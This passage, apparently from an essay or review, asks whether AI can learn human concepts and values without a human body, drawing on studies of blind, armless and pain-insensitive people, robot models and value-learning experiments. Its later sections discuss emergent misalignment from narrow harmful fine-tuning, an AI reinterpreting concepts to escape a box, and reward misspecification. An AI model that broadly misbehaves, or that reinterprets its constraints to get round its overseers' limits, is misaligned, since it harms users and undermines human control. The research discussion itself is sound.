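Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants lacked some of the facts. Only half said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants, according to Barratt (2021) in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely of two books. The two groups also reasoned similarly about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green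 gems that the islanders used for power. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is the reverse of what Locke expected.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The estimates of 19 blind people correlated at 0.59 with the average estimates of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for another 19 sighted people. The blind people seemed to work out their answers from an object's purpose. One explained that fairy tale books are for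 children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

A text-only version of GPT-4 did the same task, and its estimates correlated with those of both groups at about 0.50. Its estimates of the difference between the two objects in each pair matched those of blind people (0.60) more closely than those of sighted people (0.23). This fits the idea that GPT-4 and blind people both rely on language, although with only 30 pairs the gap could be partly due to chance. GPT-4 also explained one answer by referring to manuals it had "seen", wording it presumably learned from people who had seen manuals.

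Blind people also know roughly which colours are alike, but their judgments don't exactly match those of sighted people. In the 1992 study *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, people ranked pairs of nine colour names by similarity, and every totally blind participant's rankings fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. In Saysani (2019), *How the Blind Hear Colour*, blind people matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that they didn't distinguish red from green.

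When the colour-blind participants in the 1992 study judged the similarity of colours they saw, their answers gave a circle of hues squashed along the red–green direction, as expected from their eyesight, but when they judged the names alone, their answers gave the normal circle. So the same person can have one concept space for colours as seen and another for colours as people talk about them. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people also link colours to emotions much as others do, whether they see the colour or read its name.

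### Furry elephants

Sight matters more for animals. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. They scored the similarity of each pair of animals as the share of a group that put them in the same pile. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

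Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, although colour was the easiest for sighted people to describe. Kim, Elli and Bedny measured ease of description with an index that is roughly the chance that two words drawn at random from the sighted participants' descriptions are the same. It was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on colour.

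Blind people's mistakes about how animals look suggest that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Almost all of the sighted participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have bare skin, but between 30% and 50% of the blind participants said that they have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, since the other two are birds. Inference also works well in some cases. Over half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted people said that they have skin. Inference helps less with colour because white animals such as polar bears, swans and sheep have little else in common.

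Another possible explanation is that people seldom mention the colours of animals because everyone can see them. Kim, Elli and Bedny knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied with an analysis of large text collections, arguing that sighted people's language does little to help someone learn typical animal colours. If they are right, the furry elephants reflect both a gap in what people say and a habit of inference. The two explanations are compatible, since learners most need to infer what people seldom mention.

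An AI could make the same sort of mistake about feelings. It might learn that hugs generally comfort people and infer that a hug will comfort someone who can't bear to be touched. Such exceptions matter a great deal to the people concerned, but other people may rarely write about them.

A difference between blind and sighted people does not always mean that one group lacks a concept. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups differ more on how similar birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than on how similar places are, such as a swamp and a bay. It also notes that sighted city-dwellers judge animals largely by their looks, while experts and people who live close to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. Sighted people can therefore also differ from one another in how they organise birds.

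### Two kinds of knowledge in one brain

People can know an object's colour without using it when they compare objects. In an earlier study that Kim, Elli and Bedny describe, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements about common objects correlated at more than 0.88, but blind people took colour into account less, even if they knew the colours. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that they did not use colour when sorting fruit and vegetables. Similarly, some language models rated words on emotion quite well but left emotions out of their lists. People, at least, may give less weight to a fact learned from others than to one learned from experience.

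In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues used brain scans to compare how blind and sighted people represent the colours of objects. Some regions held colour knowledge only in sighted people. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, held it in both groups. The review *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* takes results like this to mean that people have two codes for such knowledge, one from the senses and one from language. This counts against Barsalou's argument that a code belonging to no particular sense would be redundant.

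The two codes seem to work together in sighted people. Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain* describes a study of 33 people who had had strokes and 35 who had not. Participants with stronger connections between the language and visual areas had clearer representations of object colours in the visual areas, and were better at matching objects to their colours. This is a correlation, but it gives some reason to think that language helps maintain even knowledge gained by seeing.

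Alfonso Caramazza, a neuroscientist who studies concepts in blind people, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that a blind person learns about red the way anyone else learns about quarks, justice or virtue. The comparison suggests that lacking a sense matters less for many of the concepts people value than it does for colour. Nobody can see justice, but most people, blind or sighted, have felt angry at being treated unfairly.

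### Understanding hands without having any

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with a few people born with no arms or very short ones. Despite some variation between them, they recognised, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people. One theory predicts that they would have trouble, because it holds that people understand an action by internally imitating it in the parts of the brain that control their own movements.

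People tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, unless that position would be awkward for a human body. Researchers had taken this bias as a sign that viewers were simulating the movement with their own arms, but people without arms showed it too. The sample is very small, but even a few such cases can refute the claim that understanding these movements requires arms.

Still, these people had spent their lives watching others use their hands, and many people born without arms handle things with their feet, so we can't use the results to draw conclusions about a learner that has never handled anything. Experience of handling things does affect people's concepts. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, blind people produced fewer silent gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but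 as many for objects both groups could handle.

### Which side is the good side?

Left- and right-handers can be compared in much larger groups. Daniel Casasanto, a psychologist, told people about a character called Bob who loves zebras and hates pandas, or the reverse, and asked them which of two boxes, one on Bob's left and one on his right, was better for the good animal. Right-handers tended to choose the right and left-handers the left. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* describes five such experiments from 2009, including ones in which people answered aloud or chose between two products or job applicants. Left-handers preferred the left even though phrases like "my right-hand man" link the right with good things.

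Casasanto's explanation is that people like what they can do easily, and each person acts more easily on one side. *Spatial metaphors and the design of everyday things* points out that changing which hand is more skilful should then change the preference. Casasanto and Chrysikou reported in 2011 that right-handers who had lost the use of their right hand after a stroke preferred the left side, and so did healthy right-handers after a few minutes of handling small objects with a bulky glove on their right hand.

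Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the first experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries. Among right-handers, 61% put the good animal on the right and 39% put it on the left. Among left-handers, 58% put it on the left, a difference of 19 percentage points, so handedness made a difference for about one person in five. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than some earlier studies suggested. In *When “good” is not always right*, for instance, 25 of 32 right-handers (78%) put the good animal on the right.

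Yamada and colleagues conclude that the preference comes from individual experience rather than culture. That may be too strong, because 77 of 138 right-handers in Iran put the good animal on the left, which would be very unlikely if the effect were the same size everywhere. The study also had only 154 left-handers, with two or three in some countries, so it couldn't compare left-handers between countries.

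Handedness is the clearest case here of a bodily difference changing something related to values, but the effect is small. Left-handers and right-handers agree about which animal Bob loves, and nobody thinks they disagree about honesty. Handedness slightly changes what people associate with "good", which can tip a choice between two similar products. An AI without hands would presumably lack this bias, and people probably wouldn't want to add it.

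### Judging pain without feeling it

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can break a bone without noticing, so they have to learn from others which injuries hurt. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared about a dozen of them with people who feel pain normally.

The patients rated the pain in written descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in photographs of faces. But when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than other people and found the videos less upsetting. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, while empathy made no such difference among other people.

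This is the most relevant result for an AI, because pain is central to so many values. It suggests that someone who has never felt pain can learn most of the concept from words and faces. It also fits Chalmers's remark about Mary, that having the experience might make some questions easier to answer. The patients did worst when they had no faces to read and had to judge from the event alone whether it would hurt. An AI has to make the same kind of judgment when it plans something new, because nobody has reacted to the plan yet.

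The patients also had advantages that an AI may lack. They could feel frightened, lonely or humiliated, and use those feelings to imagine pain. Those with more empathy seem to have partly made up for the missing sensation by caring about the victim. In Byrnes's terms, they lacked one innate signal but still had the drive that makes another person's suffering unpleasant. To find out what a concept of pain is like without that drive too, researchers would need to study a learner that lacks both.

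All the people in these studies had human brains, drives and childhoods, so the studies isolate only the effect of the body, one part at a time. Even this isolation is incomplete, because the brain adapts to what the body lacks. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision also responds to language. The blind participants may therefore be better at learning from words than sighted people. They may also not be typical of blind people, since Bedny's group recruited many of them at conventions of the National Federation of the Blind.

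### An agent in a small square room

A machine can lack much more than one sense or limb, and researchers can choose what to give it. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained networks to control an agent in BabyAI, a simple simulated world of square rooms that contain coloured balls, boxes and keys. Each network receives a view of the area around the agent and an instruction such as "go to the red ball", then chooses one of six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The networks had no prior knowledge of what the words meant and learned them only by copying the actions of a program that could already carry out the instructions.

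Milano and Nolfi then compared the network's vectors for all 108 possible instructions with other models' vectors for the same sentences, using nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=15$. The agent's overlap with the language models LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek was about 0.7, and it was almost as high with BLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The language models overlapped with one another at 0.83 to 0.93. The agent's overlap was much lower with CLIP (0.31), also trained on pictures and captions, and with BERT (0.35), an older language model. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared representations.

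The scores depend heavily on how the instructions are built. Each instruction combines one of six opening phrases, one of six colours and one of three objects, for a total of $6\times6\times3=108$. Each therefore shares its colour with 17 others and its opening phrase with 17 others. If two systems both sort the instructions by colour and order them at random within each colour, their expected overlap is $k/17$ for $k$ up to 17. The same holds if they both sort by opening phrase.

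| $k$ | Agent and the three language models | Both sort by one feature, otherwise random | Luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The measured scores never exceed what such crude sorting would produce. The overlap is therefore no evidence of any finer match between the systems, though they may not actually sort this way. A language model would tend to place sentences with the same words close together even if it had learned nothing about balls or keys.

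A second test also showed only modest similarity. Milano and Nolfi rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch. The mismatch was about 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models, on a scale where unrelated vectors score about 1.

The agent was also embodied only in a limited sense. Windridge thinks a learner needs to try things out and see what happens, but this agent learned only from another program's recorded actions. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the world and its vocabulary are very simple, and that similar geometry doesn't mean identical grounding.

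### Robots that succeed

Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, studied models that control robot arms, and asked whether the better ones represent scenes in a way that matches the movements the scenes call for. They used recordings of robot arms that people had controlled remotely, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each recording, they took one camera image and the instruction, and obtained the model's vector for the pair.
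2. They took the path of the arm's gripper over the next few moments, including when it opened or closed.
3. They found each recording's nearest neighbours by vector and by path, and measured how far the two sets overlapped.

Across 12 models that turn pictures and instructions into movements, this score correlated with success at simulated tasks at 0.72. For five models that controlled a real robot, the correlation was 0.83. The score also helped predict which of eight general vision-language models would do well after robot training (0.68), but their scores at answering questions about pictures did not (−0.15). Each comparison included few models, and Xie and colleagues note that they haven't shown that raising the score would improve a robot.

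This supports a version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for robots, but it doesn't show that successful robots have human concepts. The standard of comparison is the movement of a robot arm. Handing someone a glass of water takes almost the same movement as handing them a glass of bleach, so the two are similar by this measure, even though only the bleach is poisonous to drink. A robot could represent both perfectly for the purpose of moving its arm without having any concept of poison.

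Training for movement may weaken the influence of language. After robot training, success correlated with the score for the models' visual representations (0.69) but not significantly with the score for their representations of the instruction (0.24). Xie and colleagues infer that the trained robots act mainly on what they see. A robot can follow an instruction like "don't touch her things" only if the words affect what it does, and having a body doesn't guarantee that they will.

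Some of the results suggest that a good representation depends on the body. For three models that control two-armed robots, the correlation with success was 0.999 when the recordings came from a two-armed robot and 0.25 when they came from a single arm, but three models are too few for either figure to be reliable. Recordings from two different kinds of single arm gave nearly the same correlation for the 12 models, so modest differences between bodies may not matter.

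### One child's view

Another approach is to train a machine on recordings of a person's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match the images to transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

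The network in this study learned words without special inborn knowledge or the ability to act. Before the study, one could have argued that learning words from so little experience required one or the other. The network learned only a small part of what a two-year-old knows, however. Ke and colleagues (2025) later found units inside the same network that respond to kinds of object whose names it had never learned. The BabyView project has since recorded far more video from more children. Networks trained on this video improved with more data but still did worse than networks trained on pictures chosen for the purpose.

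The child's camera recorded what the child looked at, so its footage captured some effects of the child's drives. A hungry infant looks at the bottle, and a frightened one looks for a parent. The network received images of the bottle and the parent but had no hunger or fear to connect with them. It could learn which things people call a bottle, and possibly when people reach for one, without learning why a hungry infant cries for one.

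### What is left of the three claims

These results count most clearly against the claim that an AI needs a human-like moving body. People without arms understand what others do with their arms, and a network that never moved learned some of a child's first words. The way people use their bodies can influence what they associate with "good", but this handedness effect is small and has little to do with what they value. It remains possible that a learner needs to have acted on *something*, since everyone in the human studies had.

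The claim about senses holds only in a weaker form. No particular sense seems necessary for understanding roughly how a concept works, or even for explaining why strawberries are red and books vary in color. Lacking a sense does change people's knowledge of particular cases, the distinctions they make within a category and how readily they use what they know. These are the parts of a concept that matter when an AI has to tell consent from giving in. Blind people still have their other senses, so these comparisons can't show what a learner with no senses would miss.

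The claim about feelings and drives is almost untested. The closest evidence comes from people who cannot feel pain, and it suggests that a learner can do without one feeling if it has most of the others. Neither BabyAI nor the robot arms involved anything like pain or the wish for company, and no one asked those models to judge whether someone had been hurt or betrayed. A fair test would give machines the same data and the same body, but only some of them a human-like social drive, and compare their judgments of cases where the victim's reaction is hidden.

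## Do values carry over when concepts match?

A machine that could recognise a hidden injury or betrayal would understand something about harm, but people would also want it to avoid doing harm. Some researchers think matching concepts are at least a necessary step towards this. One way an AI can learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and works out which rewards would explain them. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that the program will get the rewards wrong if it misjudges how the person pictures the situation. For example, if a pedestrian stands in a bike lane because she hasn't noticed it, a program that assumes she has noticed could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

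In an earlier version of the paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave more ordinary cases. For example, people who don't apply for federal aid may not know they are eligible, so an AI shouldn't conclude that they don't want the money.

### Alice and the unlocked doors

Let $a$ be the actions that the program sees and $r$ a guess about what the person finds rewarding. The usual method applies Bayes' rule to the reward alone:

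$$P(r\mid a)\propto P(a\mid r)\,P(r).$$

$P(r)$ is how likely the guess was beforehand, and $P(a\mid r)$ is how likely someone with those rewards would be to act this way. The sign $\propto$ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. To calculate $P(a\mid r)$, the program assumes that the person knows the true situation and plans well.

Rane and colleagues add the person's construal $c$, the simplified picture of the situation that she plans with:

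$$P(r,c\mid a)\propto P(a\mid r,c)\,P(r)\,P(c).$$

This form assumes that what she wants is independent of what she notices. The paper's own version uses a joint probability $P(r,c)$, which allows the two to depend on each other.

In their example, Alice is looking for coffee in a city laid out as a grid, and she prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She could cut through some unlocked buildings on the way, but she may not notice that they are unlocked and may take a longer route to the bakery. A program that assumed she knew about the shortcut might decide that she enjoys walking, but it would still get her favourite right. The mistake is worse if the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she thinks the building is locked, she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and the program might decide that she prefers it.

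An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both places, she goes to her favourite 95% of the time, and when she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes to that one. The program receives her choices on three maps. On the first, she goes to the bakery, which opens onto the street. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food place.

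| Alice prefers | Notices the doors | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A program that assumes Alice notices the doors compares only the first and third rows. If all four rows are equally likely beforehand, that program assigns a 95% probability to her preferring fast food, while a program that considers all four rows assigns a 91% probability to her preferring the bakery.

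Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They used three mazes and four kinds of simulated walker. Each walker either noticed or overlooked some openings in the walls, and preferred either a pink or a yellow goal. The reward-only program and the joint program both worked when the walkers noticed the openings. A walker who overlooked them and preferred the pink goal could reach it in only one of the three mazes. In that case, the reward-only program gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the joint program gave the right one.

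They also derive a limit on how much the mistake can cost. If $T$ describes what each action really leads to and $\tilde T$ what the person thinks it leads to, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward one step later. The last factor is 2 for someone who mistakes an open door for a wall. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 180. But total discounted reward can then only range from −10 to 10, so no loss could exceed 20 anyway. The formula therefore tells us little about mazes like these, and the simulations are the better evidence.

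A hundred people watched the same walkers and answered the same questions. In the hard case, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred the pink goal, and at least 98% were right in each of the other three cases. Their answers correlated with the joint program's at 0.97 and with the reward-only program's at 0.76, though each correlation is based on only four cases. Participants had been told that some walkers might not be paying attention to the openings, according to the instructions reproduced in the 2023 version by Rane and colleagues. So the experiment shows that people can use this explanation when somebody offers it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

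### Modelling a concept and sharing it

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful program's model of the city differed from Alice's because it correctly showed the doors as unlocked. The program also had a model of her concepts, which was enough for it to succeed. This fits Carlsmith's view that an AI can have strange concepts as long as it understands the human ones.

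The program also needs to have the right construal on its list. If it gives the person's actual picture of the situation a probability of zero, then $P(r,c\mid a)$ stays at zero for that picture however long the program watches her. For example, if an official hands back an envelope of money, a program without the concept of a bribe can only choose among wrong explanations, such as that he dislikes money. Rane and colleagues wrote a two-entry list themselves, and they accept that such a simple list would be clearly insufficient in the real world.

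Allowing for ignorance has a drawback too, because it makes people's choices weaker evidence of what they want. If the program has seen Alice only once, going for fast food while the bakery was in a courtyard, it should give the bakery a probability of 35%. If it had been certain beforehand that she never notices doors, the figure would be 50%, meaning that her choice had not changed its estimate. An AI that assumed ignorance too readily could dismiss almost any decision as a misunderstanding and give people what it thought they would have wanted.

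### Learning which actions are bad

Besides watching people, an AI can learn values by acting and having people tell it how good or bad each action was. Ideally it would need few of these lessons and do nothing terrible while learning. For example, after being told that stealing sweets is bad, it should avoid stealing in general. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether an AI learns better from such feedback when it judges the similarity of actions as people do.

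Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had people rate each from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty. People also judged how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarity matrices for the same actions from about twenty language models, and a simple learning program used one matrix at a time. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

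The program estimates the rating of a new action from its similarity to actions it already knows:

$$\hat y = k^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

Here $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ holds the similarities among the known actions, and $k$ holds the new action's similarity to each of them. For example, the known actions might be "leave a shop without paying for sweets", rated 20, and "take a lost wallet to the police", rated 90, with a similarity of 0 to each other. Measured from a neutral 50, their ratings are −30 and +40. The new action is "take home an unlocked bicycle". A person might rate its similarity to the two known actions as 0.8 and 0.1, which gives $0.8\times(-30)+0.1\times 40=-20$, or a rating of 30. A machine that groups actions by whether the object was lying unattended might use 0.2 and 0.7, which gives +22, or a rating of 72, so it would take the bicycle.

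On the 25 new actions, programs with more human-like similarities earned more reward on nine of the ten scales. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The exception was the difficulty scale, and Wynn and colleagues think an action's difficulty may depend too much on the individual.

The evidence for safer learning is weaker. While the programs were still learning, those with more human-like similarities took *more* bad actions on the morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty scales. These correlations were small (0.10 to 0.22), and most reversed when Wynn and colleagues compared similarities only among the 25 actions used for learning. Many of the smaller correlations would not be statistically significant across twenty models, so the paper's very low p-values seem to come from counting repeated runs of the same model separately.

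In a control experiment, programs that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions took about 594 immoral actions in 1,000 turns, compared with 38 for programs that used human similarities. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length-based similarities did better. So human-like similarities help because the ratings come from people, and they have no general advantage.

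Wynn and colleagues also gave a version of the task to nine chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most took less than one immoral action on average, and human-like similarities made only a slight difference. The models' developers had already trained them on human preferences, so the task was too easy to show much about such models even in 2024.

### When partly human concepts are worst

An earlier study suggests that becoming more human-like doesn't always help. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, considered a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" The student disagrees with the teacher about a share $\epsilon$ of such comparisons, so that share of the answers will mislead it. The useful information per answer is

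$$C=1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon),$$

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to $1/C$. With 10% disagreement it needs nearly twice as many as a student who always agrees, and with 30% more than eight times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student who disagrees 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. A graph of learning against agreement is therefore U-shaped.

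Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with over 425,000 human similarity judgements and found that the most and least human-like networks performed better than those in between. On paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, the five most human-like networks were right 61.6% of the time, the five closest to average human-likeness 39.2%, and the five least human-like 51.3%. The networks' ability to learn a category from a few examples followed a similar pattern. With only one example, similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the variation in that ability.

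The theory doesn't obviously explain this result, though. In the theory, the student at the far end of the U reverses human judgements, but it would be surprising if many real networks disagreed with people more often than they agreed. A simpler explanation is that some designs happen to learn well without being human-like. All the networks of one design, BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples.

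Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't extend the U shape to values, which they think require human-like representations. That is plausible, since a network can recognise a toy dog by features that people ignore, but it has to follow human judgement to predict what people will find unfair. Simulations by Wynn and colleagues also suggest that a poor match can be worse than none. When they scrambled the similarities enough, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately.

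### Knowing what harm is and not caring

The main objection to relying on matched concepts is that an AI can understand harm without aiming to avoid it. In Wynn's program, the estimate is proportional to the ratings, so if someone reversed them, turning −30 into +30 and +40 into −40, the estimate for taking the bicycle would change from −20 to +20. The program would learn to behave badly as fast as it had learned to behave well, and its human-like similarities would help just as much. Training on human similarity judgements, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did with pictures, could improve $k$ and $K$, but the ratings, $y$, set the goal.

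Wynn and colleagues partly accept this, calling human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. A person who understands cruelty usually dislikes it, but people also have drives of the kind Byrnes describes, which make another person's suffering unpleasant to think about, and the formula includes nothing that plays that role.

So developers also have to connect the AI's goals to the right concept. John Wentworth calls a version of this difficulty the pointers problem. People value things as they exist in their own picture of the world, and they can't directly observe much of what they value. If a woman wants her friend to be free of pain, her wish isn't met when he smiles and she believes he is well but he is still in pain. To act on her wish, an AI needs something in its own picture of the world that corresponds to the friend's pain, and its goal has to depend on that rather than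 on the evidence for it.

Matching concepts would solve part of this problem by giving the AI something for the goal to refer to. Even then, some values may refer to nothing in the AI's picture of the world. For example, a man might believe that his dead grandmother is watching over him and want her to be proud of him. If the AI's picture of the world doesn't include a grandmother watching over him, it is unclear what acting on his wish would mean.

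The other part is harder, because developers train an AI with evidence, such as ratings or pictures. Armstrong gave an example on AXRP. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, filling the universe with such videos always fits its training at least as well as making people happy. He is still fairly hopeful, because an AI with a good model of the world would also consider that the videos are about real people. That explanation fits the data far better than, for example, stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If developers can rule out the videos themselves as the goal, the next best explanation may be roughly what they wanted. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but hasn't proved it.

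### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that training can teach a model a broader concept than anyone intended. Researchers further train a finished language model on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme-sports advice. The model then behaves badly in unrelated conversations too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that earlier work found similar directions associated with this behaviour in the internal states of separately trained models, and that moving a model's states along these directions could influence the behaviour.

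One explanation is that the model already grouped bad medical advice with other harmful things, much as people do, and that the training made it more likely to produce anything in that group. If so, the experiments are a practical example of a model having a concept of harm without caring about avoiding it. More encouragingly, the effects of training on a few kinds of good behaviour might spread in the same way.

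Some evidence supports this idea. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal responses to particular questions before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. So a model's existing representations seem to influence where the bad behaviour spreads. They also found that the spread was uneven, which is hard to explain if the training simply reversed one general attitude to harm.

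*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is less favourable, reporting that the effect is real but brittle. The models' apparent rapid recovery after a handful of good examples depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were equal, the models could go through repeated cycles of bad and good behaviour. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change, which makes a single switch for harm less likely.

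*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when the extra training makes only a very small adjustment. But it cites work showing that measured misalignment changes substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore pairs each harmful training dataset with an otherwise similar harmless one. It calls the reason for the broad effect an open question.

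A little training can probably change what a model does across many subjects. The model presumably keeps its concept of harm when its behaviour changes, so good concepts may not be enough to keep its values good. It is much less certain whether the training acts on a human-like concept of harm.

### The rectangle that gains a height

Even an AI that cared about the right things would go on learning, and Sotala worried about what would happen to its values when it acquired a concept that people didn't have in mind when they taught it. He imagined creatures on a flat plane who have marked out a rectangle as forbidden and then discover that space has a third dimension. The forbidden area could now be a column that goes up forever, a box with a roof, or the original flat patch, which anyone may fly over.

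All the examples the creatures saw had a height of zero, where the three readings agree, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't help decide between them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's lead box could raise the same problem. An AI that has learned to stay inside the box might study quantum mechanics, decide that "inside" is not a fundamental notion, and find a way out that its new concepts don't count as leaving.

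People faced a real case of this when the aeroplane was invented. An old legal maxim held that whoever owned the ground also owned the space above it, up to the heavens, but until then few people had reason to care. Courts and legislators had to decide whether to take the maxim literally, and eventually limited ownership to a certain height. Sotala guesses that they consulted values they already had. A plane high overhead does the owner no harm, and flying would be almost impossible if pilots needed permission from every landowner below.

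He proposed that an AI do the same. When it gains a new concept, it should work out which way of redrawing its old concepts would bring the most reward, as defined by its old picture of the world. He compared this to a physicist who learns that location is ill-defined in quantum mechanics. She still avoids stepping out of a sixth-floor window, because she still cares about staying healthy and seeing her friends, and her new theory doesn't change what the fall would do to her.

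The proposal works only if the old rewards help evaluate the new case. Sotala suggests that the flat creatures may have forbidden the rectangle because it contains monsters that eat them. If so, they can ask whether the monsters jump. An AI that has only the rule, and not the reason for it, has no way to choose between the column and the box.

Cannell objected that the proposal moves the difficulty to the original reward. Designers would have to write it in terms of a poor early picture of the world, and it would still have to give the right results after the AI became superintelligent. He thought a high reward for staying in the box was probably a very bad start, because a powerful AI could satisfy it in a perverse way. He also pointed out that the AI must be rewarded for good things it believes have happened, not for those it merely imagines, and that the two are hard to tell apart inside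 a mind. Sotala agreed that the starting point was a key problem and said he had no good answer to it.

The history of flight is also more complicated than the proposal suggests, because the answer the old values gave depended on whose values they were. One reader noted that countries require permission for foreign aircraft to cross their territory, so the law kept a state's claim to the sky while cutting back a farmer's. Sotala accepted that some landowners probably cared more about controlling everything above their land than about other people's convenience.

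### One concept with several heirs

Armstrong calls the breakdown of an old concept "model splintering" and the attempt to extend the concept past that point "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP interview, he describes a range of changes, from repainting a car, which is obviously still a car afterwards, to upheavals like the arrival of relativity, which changed what physicists meant by mass and energy.

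Some old concepts have more than one successor. "Hot" once covered both how warm the weather was and how warm it felt. Physics now defines temperature exactly, while neuroscience studies the feeling, and both concepts come directly from the old one. Moral concepts can also develop in surprising directions. Armstrong sees a fairly direct path from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, though the men who wrote the statement didn't intend that result.

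He therefore wants an AI to notice when a concept has split and to list the possible meanings instead of choosing one. When the AI in his example of happy pictures first sees a smiling face labelled "sad", it should produce two versions of its goal, one for smiles and one for words. His company, Aligned AI, published a test of this ability for image classifiers.

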